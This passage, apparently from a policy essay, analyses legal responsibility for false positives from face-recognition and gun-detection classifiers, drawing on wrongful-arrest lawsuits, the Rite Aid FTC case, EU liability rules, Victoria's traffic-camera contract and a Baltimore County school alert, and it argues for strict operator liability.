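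Officers arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank.

Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked for judgment in his favour before either side produced evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in November 2026, so the suit continues. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't decide whether Kilmer is liable, because at this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may support him.

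A warrant normally protects an officer against a claim of false arrest. The officer loses that protection if they knowingly or recklessly made misleading statements to get the warrant and the rest of the application would not have justified an arrest. Kilmer stated in his signed complaint that he had found Osorio's photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the video, but he did not mention face recognition. The rest of the complaint described the crime, so only the match linked Osorio to it.

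Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no court had held it unconstitutional to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that existing cases already forbade arrests based on unreliable evidence or reckless falsehoods, and that some conduct is so obviously unlawful that no similar precedent is needed. According to Diario Judicial, Meredith imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person on a street, then seeks a warrant for one of them based on its answers and tells the court that he used investigative tools.

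The comparison understates the software's value, because a match, unlike the toy's answer, makes it more likely that someone is the suspect. Meredith himself thought that face recognition was probably more reliable. But a detective who does nothing to test a lead can't tell how reliable it is, and neither can a judge who doesn't know where the lead came from.

If Osorio's account is correct, Kilmer was not in a moral crumple zone. He had a clear picture of the suspect, and more than four months passed between the visit to the bank and the arrest. His department had also warned in its policy that a match was only a lead.

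Richard Jager, who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno on his supervisor's instructions, is closer to being in one. Biometric Update reports that his department had no policy on face recognition, that he said its custom was to accept the matches, and that he may have made hundreds of such arrests. Jager still deserves some blame for disregarding Killinger's driving licence. But his acceptance of full responsibility doesn't excuse the people who let the custom develop, and disciplining only him would leave the custom in place.

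A person can also be wrongly arrested and be unable to prove that any officer broke the law. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023. She spent 10 hours in jail, and the police later admitted that she was the wrong suspect. In August 2025 a judge dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer said she would appeal.

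Unlike the case against Osorio, the case against Woodruff appeared to have corroboration. Face-recognition software led the police to put her photograph in a line-up, and the carjacking victim then picked her. But a victim who remembers the carjacker well may pick the same lookalike that the software did, so the line-up could repeat the software's mistake while seeming to confirm the match. Detroit police no longer make arrests based on line-ups produced by a face-recognition search, which may protect others but doesn't compensate Woodruff.

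Even when a claim succeeds, the officer rarely pays. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in the American police civil rights cases she studied. The city therefore tends to pay when someone sues an individual officer over that officer's conduct. This gives the city some reason to improve its procedures, but only if the plaintiff first proves that an officer was at fault.

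### Operators and the Rite Aid case

In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city is not liable for a constitutional violation merely because it employs the officer who committed it. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train its staff led to the violation.

Killinger's lawyers have asked a judge to find that Reno meets this test. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes some of their evidence. A detective watched footage of the man the casino had actually banned and saw that he was not Killinger. She concluded that the arrest was wrongful, but court records show that she was ordered not to write a report about it. A report might have led the department to change how officers treated matches. Without one, managers could more easily say they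 had not known about the problem.

Estimates of the casino's error rate also differ. Its security director testified that about 10 per cent of alerts were false, while a former guard swore that the figure was closer to 50 per cent. If the guard is right, an alert is about as likely to identify the wrong person as the right one. A police department that acts on another organisation's classifier should find out its error rate before making arrests.

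In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused an operator, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, of using face recognition unfairly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software alerted employees when a customer seemed to match someone on a list of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. According to the FTC's complaint, employees followed, searched or publicly accused people because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

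Most of the failures in the complaint came before an employee saw an alert. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards, and had not trained employees adequately. Many pictures on its list were of poor quality. One picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in less than a week. Head office could have noticed immediately that the same "shoplifter" was turning up all over the country, which an employee in one store could not have known.

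To settle the case, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. It disputed the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. Rite Aid had to fix the problem, but the wrongly accused customers received no money under the settlement.

The EU's AI Act will place comparable duties on shops that use face recognition, and these duties are now due to start in December 2027. Article 26 requires an operator to monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. A company that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

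Those fines go to the authorities, and the Act doesn't give the wrongly accused customer a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The customer would have to claim under another law, such as the GDPR, which allows compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of personal data.

### Vendors and product liability

Vendors often tell customers not to rely on their products' results. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that Clearview AI tells users of its platform that results are leads, not definitive identifications. Cleveland police allegedly relied mainly on one of these leads when investigating a killing in 2024. They obtained a warrant to search the suspect's home without telling the judge about the software, and found a gun that they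 said was the murder weapon. A trial judge barred prosecutors from using the evidence, and they appealed. The police's omission put the prosecution at risk without any consequence for Clearview.

Angela Lipps's lawsuit against the City of Fargo and a detective cites such disclaimers as a reason the police should have looked for other evidence, according to Biometric Update.

A disclaimer is a reasonable defence if the customer can avoid the error by following it, as the Fargo detective could have, but a weaker one for faults the customer can't see or correct. The former casino guard in Reno said the software gave similarity scores of 100 per cent to people who sometimes looked nothing like the person on the list. A guard who sees "100%" on a screen will probably give it more weight than a warning in the contract. The vendor should have the duty to change the display because it could do so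 for all its customers at once.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier to claim against a vendor. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and the table shows how this limit applies to errors by a defective classifier.

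| Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Police injure a student after a false gun alert | Yes |
| A wrongful arrest causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A wrongly arrested man loses two weeks' wages but suffers no injury | No |
| A driver pays a wrong fine | No |
| Shop alerts are wrong more often for one racial group | No, not for discrimination alone |
| A shop loses stock because the software misses thieves | No, because only individuals can claim |

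The directive therefore leaves out the most common harms of footage screening, mistaken fines and brief stops. Other laws may cover them, but usually with different requirements.

Even an injured claimant must show that the product was less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. A single false alert doesn't prove this, because any useful classifier makes some errors. The directive helps claimants by letting courts order the vendor to disclose evidence and requiring them to presume a defect if the vendor refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

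A vendor can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it on the grounds that someone else, such as a careless officer, also contributed to the damage. Its warnings can still affect how much safety people were entitled to expect, so a disclaimer may help it argue that there was no defect.

### Victoria's contract with its vendor

An operator can use a contract to hold the vendor responsible for failures that product liability doesn't cover. Victoria's justice department measures Jenoptik, which runs its phone and seatbelt cameras, against 21 performance indicators. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) says these include how accurately Jenoptik finds potential offences and how long it takes to send images to the police. For some indicators, Jenoptik reports its own results and the department doesn't verify them.

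Jenoptik's figures may be right, but the company has an obvious interest in reporting good ones. Suppose it reported that 99 per cent of its reviewers' decisions were correct, and the department rechecked 500 of those decisions, chosen at random. The department would expect to find about 5 mistakes if the figure was right, but about 25 if the true accuracy was 95 per cent. At five seconds a picture, the check would take about 42 minutes. VAGO recommended that the department independently verify the self-reported data, and the department accepted the recommendation.

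What an indicator counts also matters. Suppose Jenoptik's reviewers have 100 doubtful pictures, 60 of which show real offences. If they send all 100 to the police, the police will reject 40 and Jenoptik will look inaccurate. If they send none, its accuracy will look better, but 60 offences will go unpunished. The police might also prefer fewer doubtful cases, since they bear the cost and risk when a driver contests a fine in court, while neither organisation bears a similar cost for a missed offence.

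The incentive to be cautious protects innocent drivers, but the department also needs to check for wrong rejections. It already examines some of the images that Jenoptik rejects and asks how the company made those decisions. The department could choose these images at random and include the share wrongly rejected among the indicators. The sample would also need to include images that the classifier rejected, since Jenoptik manages the software too.

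A vendor could meet all 21 indicators while the cameras failed to make the roads safer. The 2022 business case included a forecast that offending would halve roughly every year. The share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt laws fell by about a third, from 0.69 per cent in July to September 2023 to 0.47 per cent in the same months of 2025, according to a government website. Halving each year would have brought it to about 0.17 per cent. In public surveys, the share of people who admitted using a phone while driving didn't fall between 2022 and 2024.

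Road deaths rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, although VAGO warns that other causes may explain the increase. The department didn't collect data on deaths linked to phones or seatbelts before the cameras started, so it can't say whether the cameras saved lives. However, it had set a revenue target of A$81 million, and VAGO estimates that the fines raised about A$89 million.

It would be unfair to blame Jenoptik for this lack of evidence, because the department decided what to measure. In 2026 the department replaced the original plan with one that has fewer expected benefits and no targets for some of them. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this is a gap in public accountability, and an independent auditor is a good remedy for it. The department only partially accepted the recommendation to improve how it measures the programme's effect on road safety.

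### The gun alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student, Taki Allen, who had been eating a bag of Doritos. Armed police arrived, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no gun. Statements from the school and from Omnilert, the vendor, together with press reports, suggest the following sequence:

1. Omnilert's software flagged what looked like a gun in footage from a school camera.
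2. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed the alert to the school district's security staff.
3. The security staff decided that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal, who had reportedly not seen the cancellation, contacted the police officer assigned to the school.
5. That officer asked the local police station for help, and officers came with their guns drawn.

The district's reviewers caught the classifier's mistake, but the police still treated Allen as a possible gunman. The simple rule for deciding when to check, *p* × *d* × *C* > *c*, assumes that a reviewer who notices an error always prevents the harm. For an alert that several people receive at once, the left side should be *p* × *d* × *s* × *C*, where *s* is the chance that the reviewer's decision stops the action. If reviewers catch nine in ten false alerts but a third of their cancellations arrive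 too late, they prevent only 60 per cent of the harm. Hiring more attentive reviewers would do little about the late cancellations.

Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, and the district's superintendent also defended the system. Each organisation may have been right about its own part. But if everyone followed the procedure and police still pointed guns at a student with a bag of crisps, the procedure was bad. One way to divide responsibility is to assign each failure to the party that could most easily have prevented it.

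| Failure | Best placed to prevent it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The software took an innocent object for a gun | Vendor | Train and test it on more lookalikes |
| The vendor's reviewers passed the alert on | Vendor | Test reviewers with known false alerts |
| The principal acted on a cancelled alert | School district | Send an alert to the principal only after security staff confirm it |
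| The police received a request for help based on the cancelled alert | School district | Require the caller to check the alert's current status |
| Officers came with guns drawn | Police | Ask whether anyone has confirmed a weapon, and look at the image |

The district should answer for this failure more than the principal, because it could fix the procedure for every school. A procedure that depends on a frightened person noticing a second message will eventually fail. The principal was the last person at the school who could have stopped the call, but she believed that a student might have a gun, and if she had been right, people could have died while she waited. Putting the blame on her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for a system failure over which she had limited control.

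The table is more useful for deciding who should fix what than for deciding who should pay Allen. The vendor could say the district had already caught its mistake, the district could say the police chose to draw their guns, and the police could say they responded reasonably to a report from a school. Allen would have to find out which of them was right, although the three parties hold nearly all the evidence.

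### Strict liability for operators

Under strict liability, an operator would have to compensate people harmed by false positives even if it had taken reasonable care. Allen could claim compensation from the school district without proving fault. The district could then recover part of the money from the vendor or the police if their failures had contributed. Woodruff could have claimed compensation from the city without showing that an officer lacked probable cause. This would require a change in American law, since under *Monell* a city is not liable for a constitutional violation merely because it employs the officer.

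The law would also have to define who the operator is. In Reno, the casino ran the software, but a city police officer made the arrest. If only the casino had to pay for false alerts, the police would have less reason to check them. A better rule would let the person arrested claim the full amount from either organisation and leave the two to divide it.

Strict liability also gives an operator a reason to consider whether to use the classifier at all. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains that a party that pays only for harm caused by carelessness has little reason to limit a risky activity that it carries out carefully. Suppose a school district takes every reasonable precaution, but its gun detector still causes $10,000 of harm a year through false alerts and brings only $6,000 of benefits a year after running costs. The district will keep the detector if it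 pays only for carelessness, but will switch it off if it pays for all the harm. Switching it off is the better result because the harm exceeds the benefit.

This also makes Matthias's gap less of a problem for victims. The operator can owe compensation even if nobody foresaw the particular error, just as an employer may have to pay for an accident that no manager could have predicted. Individual blame can still depend on what each person knew and could do. Kilmer could still face personal consequences if he misled a court, regardless of who paid Osorio.

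Holding only the operator liable can leave the vendor with too little reason to improve its product. Suppose 100 school districts use the same software, and each suffers $500 a year of harm from false alerts. The vendor could halve that harm for $10,000. The improvement would save the districts $25,000 a year in total, but no district would pay $10,000 to save itself $250. If the districts could recover their losses from the vendor, it would face $50,000 of claims a year and have good reason to improve the software. Contract clauses that disclaim all the vendor's responsibility remove that reason, so the law might need to prevent them.

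The threat of having to pay compensation is also weaker for public bodies. A police force may not notice compensation paid from a city's general budget, and the taxpayers who fund it may include the people the force wrongly stops. Compensation therefore can't replace the duty to fix the system. Detroit paid $300,000 to a man police had wrongly accused of shoplifting, but the rule against arrests based solely on face recognition probably did more for other residents.

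Strict liability suits false positives better than misses. Suppose one school's detector finds six of every ten guns, and the neighbouring school has no detector. If the first school had to pay for every shooting with a gun its detector missed, it would face claims that its neighbour would not, even though it had made its students safer. That would discourage schools from buying detectors. For misses, it makes more sense to require the operator to test the system, publish the results and pay if it carelessly ignored a fault, such as a camera it knew was pointing at a wall.

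The comparison changes if the operator removed another safeguard because it trusted the classifier. Suppose human observers on fishing vessels used to notice nine in ten illegal catches, and the authority replaces them with cameras and a classifier that finds only six in ten. The authority's decision caused the three extra misses and left the people who depend on the fishery worse off, so the authority should answer for those misses even if the software performs exactly as the vendor promised.
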